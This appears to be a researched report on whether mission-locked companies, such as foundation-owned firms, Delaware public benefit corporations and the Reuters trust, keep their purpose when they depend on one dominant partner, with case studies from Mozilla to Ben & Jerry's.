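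Mozilla's dependence on Google began early and has barely changed. ITPro's *Mozilla heavily reliant on Google revenue* reported that one search contract brought in about 85% of Mozilla's $66.8 million revenue in 2006. Google supplied 90% of Mozilla's royalties in both 2012 and 2013, according to Internet News' *Mozilla 2013 Revenue Reported at $314 Million* (2014). Fortune (2024) put Google's payments at $510 million out of $593 million in 2022, or 86%. That figure is probably a little high, because the Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts list $510.4 million as royalties from all sources. Mozilla's revenue had grown about ninefold since 2006, but it had found no other source of income as large as Google.

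Mozilla had tried to replace Google once. When their contract ended in November 2014, Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States under a five-year agreement. Yahoo replaced Google's money almost immediately, but users disliked its search results. Mozilla later wrote that some switched their searches back to Google and others stopped using Firefox altogether. Each user who left made Firefox worth less to the next bidder.

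Mozilla's agreement with Yahoo allowed it to leave and still claim the guaranteed annual payments if another company bought Yahoo and Mozilla found the buyer unacceptable. Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in 2017. That November, Mozilla ended the agreement and again made Google, the partner it had been trying to depend on less, its default search engine in the United States. Yahoo's new owner sued, Mozilla countersued, and they eventually settled. The clause gave the small nonprofit more leverage to leave than its ownership structure could have.

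An antitrust case against Google then threatened Mozilla's revenue. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to ban such payments. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that the ban would be an existential threat. Mozilla stood to lose about 85% of its revenue in the United States. PPC Land, a trade publication, noted that Google can fund Chrome from advertising, while Apple and Microsoft can fund their browsers from devices and software. Firefox has no comparable business to support it.

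In September 2025 Judge Mehta let Google's payments to Mozilla continue, as It's FOSS (2025) reported. He later limited default agreements to one year at a time, and both Google and the government appealed early in 2026. Mozilla therefore still had its income in 2026, but on shorter contracts. The one-year limit makes it easier for Mozilla to switch if a better bidder appears, but otherwise it mainly shortens the period for which Mozilla can plan.

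The foundation has kept all its formal powers over Mozilla, and Google owns no part of the company and has no seat on its board. The business has survived too, but in 2025 that depended on a court's decision about Google's contracts.

### Which of Mozilla's choices can we trace to Google?

The clearest example is Firefox's default search engine, which Google pays Mozilla to be. Mozilla is a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy, yet it sends most of its users' searches to the world's largest advertising company unless they change a setting. Mozilla's defence is that users prefer Google, and this is supported by the fact that people switched back to Google when Yahoo was paying to be the default. Since Google is both the paying partner and the users' preference, the choice doesn't show what Mozilla would do if the two conflicted.

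Mozilla's position in the antitrust case also follows from its dependence on Google's payments. Mozilla is committed to competition on the internet, yet it opposed a ban on those payments that was meant to increase competition in search. It had a serious argument, since the ban could have removed one of the few independent browsers while Google kept Chrome. But an organisation with other income could have weighed these two effects without its own survival at stake. Nothing suggests that Google asked for Mozilla's support or needed to ask for it.

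Other Mozilla decisions went against Google's interests. Since 2019 Firefox has by default blocked many of the third-party cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites, even though Google earns most of its money from advertising and was again Mozilla's main source of revenue. Firefox also kept the feature that the strongest ad blockers rely on after Chrome had removed it. Google still kept renewing the contract. These decisions are the best evidence that the mission still affects the product, because Mozilla risked annoying its dominant partner to protect its users.

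An earlier episode is more ambiguous. In 2013, when Google supplied nine-tenths of its royalties, Mozilla prepared to block third-party cookies and then held the change back. The change reached users six years later, when Google was again paying Mozilla. Google's influence could explain the delay, but advertisers generally were also protesting, and Mozilla's engineers said the method blocked some harmless cookies and missed some harmful ones. No public record settles the cause.

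Mozilla's move into advertising is an indirect effect of dependence, because a browser maker with more varied income would have had less reason to make it. Mozilla's strategic plan for 2025 and later describes privacy-preserving advertising as a source of income "independent from search". In 2024 it tested a way for advertisers to measure results inside Firefox, and a European privacy group complained that users hadn't consented. Mozilla had developed the underlying idea with Meta, so the design shouldn't be attributed to Google.

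Mozilla has a mixed record of holding to its mission. It has protected users from tracking at some risk to its main contract, but it has not found a way to both offer private search by default and pay its staff. The reason may be less that Google pressures it than that no one else will pay as much for searches.

### Zeiss and ASML

The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all the shares of Zeiss. Ernst Abbe, the physicist who created the foundation, wrote its charter in 1896, committing it to the company's future, fair treatment of employees, and science. Schröder and Thomsen describe how the foundation uses its returns to meet the company's capital needs, share surplus with staff, and support research and community projects.

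Zeiss's chip division makes the lenses and mirrors for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Its main customer is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML has no other supplier for these optics, and Zeiss has no other customer for the most advanced ones. The division brings in more than a third of Zeiss's revenue, and medical equipment, microscopes and spectacle lenses provide most of the rest. The mirrors took decades of joint development, and another optics company would need many years to match them. Zeiss would have to wait at least as long for a new manufacturer of lithography machines.

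In the bargaining model, both sides would therefore lose a great deal by separating. Zeiss could survive the loss of ASML as a smaller company, but ASML could hardly ship a machine without Zeiss, so the foundation-owned company has, if anything, the stronger position. This mutual dependence probably explains why the relationship has looked more like a joint project than a contest. ASML bought a minority stake in Zeiss's chip-optics division and helped pay for the research and factories behind the next generation of machines. That money reduced the risk of a hold-up for Zeiss, which would otherwise have paid for equipment that only one customer could use. The stake also tied ASML's profits to the division's.

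The Zeiss foundation's constitution rules out a sale of the company, so ASML couldn't buy all of Zeiss as General Motors bought Fisher Body. But the constitution didn't stop Zeiss from selling ASML part of a subsidiary. A lock on a parent company's shares may still let a partner buy into the division that the partner depends on, and a company that wants to prevent this has to prohibit it in its charter.

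The business has survived, and the foundation still formally controls the division through Zeiss. It is harder to judge whether the mission has held, because ASML's orders help pay for the research and employment that the charter promotes. There is no well-documented case of ASML wanting something the charter forbade. Zeiss is good evidence that a mission-locked company can survive extreme dependence on a partner that depends on it just as much, but it is little evidence about one-sided dependence.

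### Novo Nordisk and Catalent

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk through a holding company, Novo Holdings, which has about 77% of the votes and about 28% of the capital. The foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support scientific and humanitarian work.

When Novo Nordisk launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in the United States in 2021, it relied on Catalent, an American contract manufacturer, to fill the injection pens. Filling is a small part of the drug's cost, but the drug can't be sold without it. At the end of that year, a Catalent plant stopped deliveries after problems with manufacturing standards, and Wegovy remained in short supply for most of 2022. Many companies fill syringes, but regulators must approve each site that fills a sterile drug, so replacing Catalent would have taken closer to a year than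 a month.

The foundation responded by buying the supplier through Novo Holdings, which acquired all of Catalent, sold three of its filling plants to Novo Nordisk and kept the rest as an investment. This resembles Klein, Crawford and Alchian's example of a newspaper publisher owning its printing press to avoid depending on an outside owner. Splitting the purchase gave the drug company the plants it needed without making it run a large contract manufacturer. The foundation could hold the remainder for years because it has no shareholders asking for a quick return.

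Few foundations could copy this. Novo Holdings had a large fortune from Novo Nordisk's success, and the deal cost many billions of dollars. A company that depends on its dominant partner for capital as well as supplies has no such reserve. The partner also has to be for sale, and Catalent was much smaller than Novo Holdings. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's main competitor in weight-loss drugs, was also a Catalent customer and publicly objected to the deal. The purchase ended the foundation's own dependence but left Lilly dependent on a company under the same control as Novo Nordisk.

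The lock passed the first and third tests easily, but the Catalent dispute was about capacity and never challenged the mission. The foundation's charter required it to protect the company's business, so its duty and commercial interest agreed. The foundation's actions in 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly, better show what its control is for. The company announced 9,000 job cuts, and after a disagreement over how quickly to renew the board, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company as well. The foundation evidently still had its power, and it used that power to demand better commercial results. This fits the Danish survival study, which found that managers were more likely to leave after a year of losses if the owner was a foundation rather than a family.

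### ZF Friedrichshafen and the carmakers

ZF makes gearboxes, chassis parts and safety equipment for vehicles. The Zeppelin Foundation, which the city of Friedrichshafen administers, owns about 94% of the company. Count Zeppelin, the airship pioneer, created the foundation. Its income now pays for social, cultural and educational projects in the city.

No single customer dominates ZF as Google dominates Mozilla, so this is the weakest of the four cases as a test of dependence on one partner. But ZF sells mainly to a handful of large carmakers whose orders rise and fall together, and a downturn can hurt it almost as much as losing one customer. Carmakers choose suppliers years before a model goes on sale, so ZF can't quickly replace lost orders, while a carmaker planning its next model can take bids from several suppliers or make the part itself. Electric cars also need simpler gearboxes than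 the ones that made ZF successful.

In 2020 ZF agreed with its workforce to rule out compulsory redundancies in Germany until the end of 2022. In July 2024 it announced it would cut between 11,000 and 14,000 of its roughly 54,000 German jobs by the end of 2028. An agreement with employee representatives in October 2025 provided for 7,600 job cuts in the division that makes electric and conventional drives, along with shorter hours and a delayed pay rise. Management planned to rely mostly on voluntary departures and early retirement. Workers protested, and their seats on the supervisory board gave them a say in the terms but did not prevent the cuts.

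The carmakers are only partly responsible for ZF's troubles. ZF borrowed heavily to buy two large American parts makers, TRW in 2015 and WABCO in 2020, and interest on that debt used up money that could have helped it through the downturn. ZF is still foundation-owned, but it no longer has the low debt that is usual for such companies.

Whether the mission failed depends on how one defines it. The foundation exists for charitable work, while ZF's promises to its workers came from labour agreements and last only as long as those agreements do. According to Thomsen's survey, Danish research finds that foundation-owned companies pay better and keep employees longer. But *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that such companies hired and fired at about the same rate as similar family firms. Foundation ownership doesn't seem to protect jobs in Germany unless a charter or contract does so explicitly.

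The foundation still formally controls ZF, which remains independent, though smaller. The city has its own reason to accept the cuts, because it relies on ZF's dividends for much of the foundation's spending on local projects. When the carmakers order less, the owner therefore also needs ZF to become profitable again.

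## What happened to public benefit corporations that relied on one partner?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't need a foundation or trust above it, so the only protection for its purpose may be what the law lets its directors consider. Many PBCs with outside investors incorporate in Delaware, so their protection depends largely on that state's law.

### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

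Section 362 of Delaware's short chapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) requires a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders, so a company could promise well-paid jobs or safer technology. No official judges whether the promise is meaningful, whereas regulators supervise the charters of Danish and German foundations.

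Section 365 requires directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but sets no weights for them. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. If a cloud company asked a laboratory to shorten its safety tests, the law would protect directors who studied the evidence and refused, but it would probably also protect directors who studied it and agreed. A director who also worked for the cloud company might lose this protection because of the conflict. Owning shares in the laboratory doesn't count as a conflict by itself.

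Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. The board chooses the goals and the measures of success, and it doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless the charter or bylaws require it.

Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $4 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $80 million. Employees, customers and neighbours can't sue on this ground, because section 365 says that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. A supplier that has bought enough shares can sue, so it could have more power to enforce the mission than the people the mission is meant to help.

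It has also become easier for a company to give up PBC status. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Delaware lowered the vote needed to become a PBC from 90% of each class of shares in 2013 to two-thirds of the voting shares in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020. The state lowered the thresholds to encourage companies to adopt the form. Until 2020, a PBC also needed a two-thirds vote to merge into a company that wasn't one, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), and that year's amendments removed the requirement. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) notes that a majority can now also vote to drop PBC status. Founders with 40% of the votes could once block either step alone, but now they need allies. A company can still write a higher threshold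 into its own charter.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors some extra freedom. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to limit the shareholding of eBay, a minority investor and competitor, partly to protect the site's public-service culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company couldn't use such a defence for a purpose unrelated to shareholder value. PBC directors would be better able to justify one. Wilson Sonsini adds that the form may relieve directors of pressure to consider only short-term value when they sell the company.

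The public benefit corporation (PBC) form helps most against a takeover. Directors of an ordinary company can already refuse a supplier's terms on business grounds, and courts rarely second-guess them. The PBC form matters when a refusal openly costs shareholders money. Even then, it allows directors to refuse the supplier but doesn't require them to, and outsiders can't enforce the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, but neither relies on the form alone.

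### AppHarvest and its distributor

AppHarvest grew tomatoes and other produce in very large greenhouses in Kentucky. In its 2021 results, the company described its purpose as growing affordable, nutritious produce while providing good jobs in Appalachia (AppHarvest, 2022). It sold its produce through Mastronardi Produce, a Canadian company that supplies supermarkets. AppHarvest warned investors that Mastronardi was its exclusive distribution partner and that most of its operations depended on a single greenhouse.

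By the first measurement, AppHarvest depended almost entirely on Mastronardi, since nearly all of its revenue came through that company. Replacement time is harder to estimate. Other companies distribute tomatoes, so AppHarvest might have found a new partner in months rather than years, but its ripe tomatoes would have spoiled by then. Its ten-year contract with Mastronardi also prevented it from moving its crop to a better bidder. General Motors had accepted a similar restriction in its contract with Fisher.

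AppHarvest relied more on Mastronardi as it ran short of money. At the end of 2022 it sold its new salad greenhouse in Berea to a Mastronardi affiliate for about $127 million and rented it back, so its only distributor also became its landlord. The turnaround plan that AppHarvest announced in 2023 listed working more closely with Mastronardi as the first of five priorities.

AppHarvest's lenders had also gained influence over who held its senior jobs. After the company replaced its chief operating officer and general counsel, one bank treated the changes as breaches of its loan agreement and waived them in return for concessions. AppHarvest's public benefit charter had no bearing on this, because the restriction came from a contract the company had signed.

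AppHarvest filed for bankruptcy in July 2023. Equilibrium, an investment firm that had financed AppHarvest's Richmond greenhouse, had already declared a default and begun to foreclose. AppHarvest (2023) disclosed a restructuring agreement with Equilibrium, Mastronardi and the affiliate that owned the Berea greenhouse. The agreement provided for a loan to keep the company running during the bankruptcy and for a stalking-horse sale, in which one buyer makes an opening bid that others can try to beat. Mastronardi took back the Berea greenhouse, and Equilibrium took over the one in Richmond. AppHarvest sold the rest of its business in the bankruptcy and stopped operating.

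AppHarvest's losses were too large to blame on Mastronardi. AppHarvest had predicted that its sales would more than double in 2022, but they rose from about $9 million to less than $15 million, and the company lost about $177 million. Even if Mastronardi had paid twice as much for every tomato, the loss would have been more than $160 million. AppHarvest had borrowed heavily to build four huge greenhouses before it had shown that it could run one profitably. Mastronardi also risked losing money, because it was AppHarvest's landlord and AppHarvest couldn't pay the rent.

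The company's mission suffered before its business did. Louisville Public Media's *A celebrated startup promised Kentuckians green jobs* (2023) reported that employees found working conditions gruelling. One worker, unnamed because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement, recalled that managers hurried Spanish-speaking workers off the site in November 2021, before Senator Mitch McConnell came to praise the company. The mission was meant to benefit people like her, but Delaware law gave her no way to enforce it unless she owned a large block of shares. No evidence connects these conditions to Mastronardi's demands.

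AppHarvest therefore passed only the first test. Its charter and PBC status were intact when it went bankrupt, but the buyers of its greenhouses had no obligation to adopt its purpose.

### Inflection and the licence-and-hire deal

Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation that made Pi, a friendly chatbot for the general public. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In 2023, Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion from investors including Microsoft.

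In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees and agreed to pay the company $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). About $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for waiving any legal rights over the mass hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The total was more than $9 million per Inflection employee.

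The deal avoided each step at which shareholders might have had to vote on the mission:

- Inflection didn't have to amend its charter, because a PBC can license its technology to anyone.
- No merger took place, so the rules on merging a PBC into another company didn't apply.
- Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. But *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* points out that Microsoft didn't formally buy any assets, and the licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use its own models.
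- The staff were free to resign. Inflection was based in California, where agreements not to join a competitor are generally void.

The old two-thirds rule would have made no difference. A golden share would have helped only if its veto covered large licences. Shareholders may have had a say through their own contracts with the company, and only they could have sued over the public benefit, but they had little reason to object because the deal compensated them. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) cited a person familiar with the deal as saying investors would be made whole, and GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft* reported that Inflection was using the licence money to pay them off.

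Suleyman and Hoffman had obvious conflicts of interest. Suleyman ran Inflection and was leaving for a senior job at Microsoft, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Delaware's safe harbour covers only disinterested directors, so both would have had good reason to stay out of the decision. But a court considers a conflict of interest only if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

Inflection survived as a legal entity. It turned from consumers to business customers and kept the rights to its technology, but Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* noted that it would have few of its AI researchers left. It had set out to build a personal AI for everyone and no longer had the people to do so. Inflection passes the first test because its legal form did not change. It seems to fail the second and third, though selling AI to businesses could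 still serve a broadly worded public benefit.

It is less clear whether this was a failure under pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) describes Hoffman and Suleyman discussing the company's uncertain future in the fall of 2023, months before the deal. Pi had attracted millions of users but didn't bring in enough revenue to cover its costs. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to withdraw anything. Inflection was also building a large cluster with the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, so Microsoft wasn't its only source of compute, and Microsoft's share of its inputs is uncertain. Inflection's main problem was paying for the next generation of models, and replacing an investor willing to fund them could have taken longer than its money would last.

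In the bargaining model, Inflection is the case where the supplier gains from a separation because it can hire the staff. Microsoft did not need to demand a concession from the company because it could make offers directly to the people it wanted. It paid $30 million for the waiver, less than 5% of its total payment, which suggests that the company's legal power to resist was worth little. Critics considered the deal effectively an acquisition, and British competition authorities later treated it as a merger and cleared it.

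### Planet Labs, Google and its government customers

Planet Labs, a listed public benefit corporation, operates satellites that photograph the Earth every day. Its stated mission is to use space to help life on Earth by making global change visible, accessible and actionable. Google has several roles in its business, much as the cloud companies do in Anthropic's. According to Planet's *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026), Google owned more than 10% of Planet's main class of shares in April 2026, hosted its data, and paid it to test a payload on prototype satellites. Planet also lists Google as a competitor.

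Planet Labs agreed in 2021 to buy $193 million of hosting from Google by January 2028. This was a large commitment for a company with revenue of $131 million that fiscal year, according to the accounts collected in edgar.tools' *Planet Labs PBC*. By the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, revenue had grown to $308 million. Planet still owed at least $67.5 million under the agreement, which it can't cancel, or a little over a fifth of that year's revenue.

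Google's hosting accounted for 16% of Planet's cost of revenue in the quarter to April 2026, far less than Microsoft's share of OpenAI's. Other clouds could store Planet's satellite images, though moving years of them would be expensive and take perhaps a year. Planet also had about $730 million in cash and short-term investments, more than twelve times what it still owed Google, so it could pay for the unused hosting and leave. Google's shares in Planet don't give it control, because Planet's founders hold more than half of all votes through shares with 20 votes each. The founders could also block any attempt to drop PBC status, so Planet's purpose depends more on their votes than on the PBC form.

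Governments have more leverage over Planet than Google does. Defence and intelligence customers supplied 65% of Planet's revenue in the quarter ($61.4 million of $94.2 million), up from 55% a year earlier, and civilian agencies supplied 17%. The two largest customers accounted for 15% and 11% of revenue, far below Google's share of Mozilla's revenue, and North America as a whole accounted for 39%. Losing one government would therefore hurt Planet, but the company would survive.

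The American government can stop buying from Planet, but it can also restrict the company's satellite imaging on national security grounds, and Planet needs its approval to operate. A demand to withhold pictures of a war would conflict with Planet's mission of making change visible. Its directors could weigh the harm to the public but couldn't ignore a lawful order. Planet also relies on a small number of launch companies. It had committed only $4.7 million to future launches, so a company's spending on a supplier can badly understate how much it needs that supplier.

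Planet clearly passes the first and third tests. It is still a PBC, its founders still hold the decisive votes, and its business is growing. The second is harder to judge because Planet's mission is so broad. Selling to armies could be a drift from helping life on Earth, but it also pays for satellites whose images help people track deforestation and floods. Commercial revenue grew by about a quarter over the year, while defence revenue grew by two-thirds. If that continues, governments will increasingly influence which satellites Planet builds, and a PBC charter gives shareholders very little basis to object.

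### xAI and the choice to leave

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up its benefit status without any supplier having demanded it. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report.

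xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its founding purpose. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it more than a year later. Goodwin notes that almost all states with benefit corporation laws require a two-thirds vote to end benefit status, but that requirement is little obstacle when one shareholder dominates.

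Dependence on a supplier doesn't explain why xAI gave up its PBC status. It bought its chips from Nvidia, as most laboratories did, but it was building its own data centre in Memphis instead of relying mainly on a cloud company, and nothing suggests that Nvidia cared about its legal form. Musk kept the decisive votes, so xAI passed the first test, but it still dropped its public benefit commitment. A PBC charter can restrain directors only as long as the shareholders want it to, and xAI's main shareholder also ran the company.

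After dropping its benefit status, xAI also gave up its independence. In May 2026, Musk said that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become part of SpaceX, his rocket company, according to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). On the same day, xAI's website announced that Colossus 1, the supercomputer xAI had built in Memphis, would supply computing power to Anthropic, which had kept its own benefit status.

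## Have trusts, special shares and mission boards held against a dominant partner?

Shareholders can vote away a public benefit charter, as xAI's main shareholder did. Trusts, special shares and mission boards give some power to people who don't gain from the profits. Thomson Reuters, Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind have each tried a version of this while depending heavily on one company.

### How trusts and special shares work

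A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustee, so English and American courts traditionally refused to recognise one unless its purpose was charitable. Delaware, Oregon and some other states now allow purpose trusts, usually with an enforcer whose job is to go to court if the trustee departs from that purpose. At Organically Grown Company, representatives of growers, employees, customers and investors also help oversee the trust.

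A trust can control a company without owning much of it. In 2022 the founding family of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the other 98%, which carries no votes, to a nonprofit.

A special share can carry vetoes, the right to elect directors, or extra votes that count only when a particular event occurs, such as a takeover attempt. Special shares rarely cover supply contracts, but the trustees at Thomson Reuters also gained a say over the company's most important contract.

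### The Founders Share at Thomson Reuters

In 1941 the British newspapers that owned the news agency Reuters set up a trust to protect its independence. When Reuters became a public company in 1984, the Founders Share Company, whose directors are known as trustees, took over that role. The Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, and the Founders Share Company now holds one special share in the combined business.

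The trustees protect five Trust Principles, which Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) sets out:

- Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.
- Thomson Reuters must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias.
- Reuters must supply unbiased and reliable news to the media, businesses, governments and others.
- Thomson Reuters must consider the many interests it serves besides the media.
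- Thomson Reuters must spare no effort to expand and develop its services so that it stays a leader in its field.

The share pays no dividends, according to the articles that Thomson Reuters (2018) filed. The company needs the trustees' written consent to sell Reuters, make a material acquisition or disposal in the Reuters business, wind itself up, or change the share's terms.

The share also gives the trustees extra votes if an outsider builds a large stake, generally 15% or more. The trustees can then take the votes that the other shareholders cast for and against a resolution, multiply both by 100 and add them to the count. Suppose a bidder with 40 of 100 votes supports a resolution, and the others split 25 for and 35 against. The resolution would normally pass by 65 to 35, but with the trustees' votes it fails by 3,535 to 2,565. If a bidder is seeking 30% or more and the trustees think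 these votes are not enough, they can claim stronger rights.

These defences don't apply to the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, which owns about 70% of the common shares. The trustees have approved it as an owner, which fits poorly with the first principle. In return, Woodbridge has promised to use its votes to support the principles.

The Reuters trustees have little authority over daily business. The company must consult them before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief, but they can't veto its decision. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then their chair, said in 2014 that they lacked the power to get "strong and tough" with management, according to *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) in The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff.

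### What the trustees gained from the 2018 sale

In January 2018 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell 55% of its financial data business to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone. The business, soon renamed Refinitiv, supplied terminals on which traders read Reuters news. Thomson Reuters (2018) announced that Refinitiv would pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for 30 years for its news and the exclusive right to distribute it to financial firms.

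The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported that the trustees accepted the changes to the Trust Principles that the sale required. The first and third principles, which had covered all of Thomson Reuters, now cover only Reuters. In giving up that wider coverage, the trustees obtained protection for Reuters' income. Under an agreement updated in December 2020, Reuters must invest all the fees from the news contract in its own business. Thomson Reuters also needs the trustees' consent for any contract change that would reduce the annual fee.

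This was probably the best time for the trustees to ask, because Thomson Reuters expected about $17 billion from the sale and needed the trustees' agreement to change the principles. Afterwards, Refinitiv would have had little reason to offer better terms.

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) bought Refinitiv in January 2021 and took over the contract. In 2025 it paid Reuters $398 million, 47% of Reuters' $853 million revenue, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Reuters earned $174 million that year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. With the same costs and no LSEG fee, it would have lost $224 million by that measure.

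Reuters couldn't replace LSEG's payments quickly. Its revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by companies that license its news to train AI models, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026). Even if its other revenue grew 12% every year, filling the gap would take more than five years. It might take less time because the end of the exclusive contract would let Reuters sell to LSEG's competitors. But the contract runs until October 2048, and at the 2025 rate LSEG still has about $9 billion to pay.

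### The contract that delayed a paywall

LSEG has promised to pay Reuters until 2048, so it can't easily threaten to leave. But the contract also restricts Reuters, and in 2021 Refinitiv used it to delay Reuters' plan to charge readers.

Reuters redesigned its website that spring and planned to charge $34.99 a month from June 1, hoping to attract professional readers and rely less on its existing customers. Refinitiv's chief executive, David Craig, wrote to Reuters in May that the agreement didn't permit a paywall and that the plan would cause Refinitiv irreparable harm. Either side could ask a New York court for an injunction, according to The Baron's *Reuters paywall breaches Refinitiv deal terms, LSE warns* (2021). Li (2021), a Reuters journalist, reported that Reuters paused both the paywall and a new legal news section within days.

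The two companies settled in January 2023. They agreed to launch consumer subscriptions and invest in 100 editorial jobs covering finance and markets, according to Flashes & Flames' *Reuters to launch subscriber news service* (2023). Reuters began charging $1 a week in October 2024, more than three years late. Reuters (2024) attributed the delay only partly to the dispute, and the lower price may reflect competition from the many other news sites selling subscriptions by then.

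The trustees could stop Reuters from accepting a lower fee, but this veto did not help here because the dispute was about what the existing contract allowed. Reuters also had no clause like the one that let Mozilla leave Yahoo and still claim its payments.

### Did editorial independence hold?

One reading of the dispute is that LSEG can limit how Reuters sells its news but not what its journalists write, and much of the evidence supports this. When the sale was announced, the investment fund GIC, one of the buyers, said Reuters would keep complete editorial independence. The strongest evidence is from 2019, when Reuters investigated Refinitiv, its largest customer, and published its findings.

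In June 2019, Refinitiv blocked several Reuters stories about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings from its customers in mainland China, after a Chinese regulator threatened to suspend its service. Over the summer it built an automatic filter that looked for words such as "Hong Kong" and "protest" in headlines. *Reuters' Distributor Blocked Company's Hong Kong Protest News*, a Reuters investigation republished by Voice of America, drew on internal Refinitiv documents and emails and reported that the company blocked more than 200 stories about the Hong Kong protests between August and December. Reuters' decision to publish the investigation suggests that its newsroom did not fear Refinitiv, its main customer.

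But that independence did not extend to distribution. Reuters could write the stories, but traders in mainland China couldn't read them on Refinitiv's terminals. The third Trust Principle requires Reuters to supply unbiased news to businesses, and a feed without the Hong Kong protests isn't unbiased. Refinitiv said it was following local law and meeting its obligations under the Trust Principles. Kim Williams, who then chaired the trustees, called its conduct "reprehensible", but he had no power to stop it.

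Thomson Reuters had mixed incentives too. It still owned 45% of Refinitiv, so it shared in the profits that Refinitiv was protecting in China. Its chief executive, Jim Smith, sat on both companies' boards (Taipei Times, 2019) and negotiated with Refinitiv over the censorship. Thomson Reuters exchanged its stake for LSEG shares in 2021 and sold the last of them in 2024. That removed the conflict of interest but also ended a financial tie between the two companies.

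LSEG's money also influences which subjects Reuters covers. Refinitiv had complained privately about Reuters' output and whether it was meeting benchmarks in the contract, according to The Irish Times' *Reuters delays paywall plans after disagreement with LSE* (2021). The 2023 settlement then paid for more coverage of Indian finance and Chinese shares. Customers can reasonably ask for more of the coverage they need, and more stories about Chinese shares aren't biased stories, but reporters assigned to the stock market can't cover other subjects at the same time.

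The paywall dispute was also partly about the mission. The fifth principle requires Thomson Reuters to expand and develop its news services, and its contract with LSEG held up one such expansion for years. LSEG has therefore affected the mission in both distribution and growth, but there is no good evidence that it has changed what Reuters reports as true.

### Ben & Jerry's and its parent

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Ben & Jerry's had long campaigned on social issues, and the merger agreement created an independent board to protect that work. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, but it could name only a minority of the directors. The independent directors chose their own successors.

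The arrangement allowed Ben & Jerry's to take positions that few large companies would. The company backed the Occupy Wall Street protests in 2011 and called for the dismantling of white supremacy after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. These campaigns probably appealed to many of its customers, so they weren't a severe test of the board's power.

A harder test came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by withdrawing pension money from Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could continue selling there under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued. In August a federal judge refused to block the sale, finding that Ben & Jerry's hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled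 in December, and the sale remained in place.

The Ben & Jerry's board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing public statements, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission, without the consultation that the merger agreement required. The co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September, saying that Ben & Jerry's had lost its independence.

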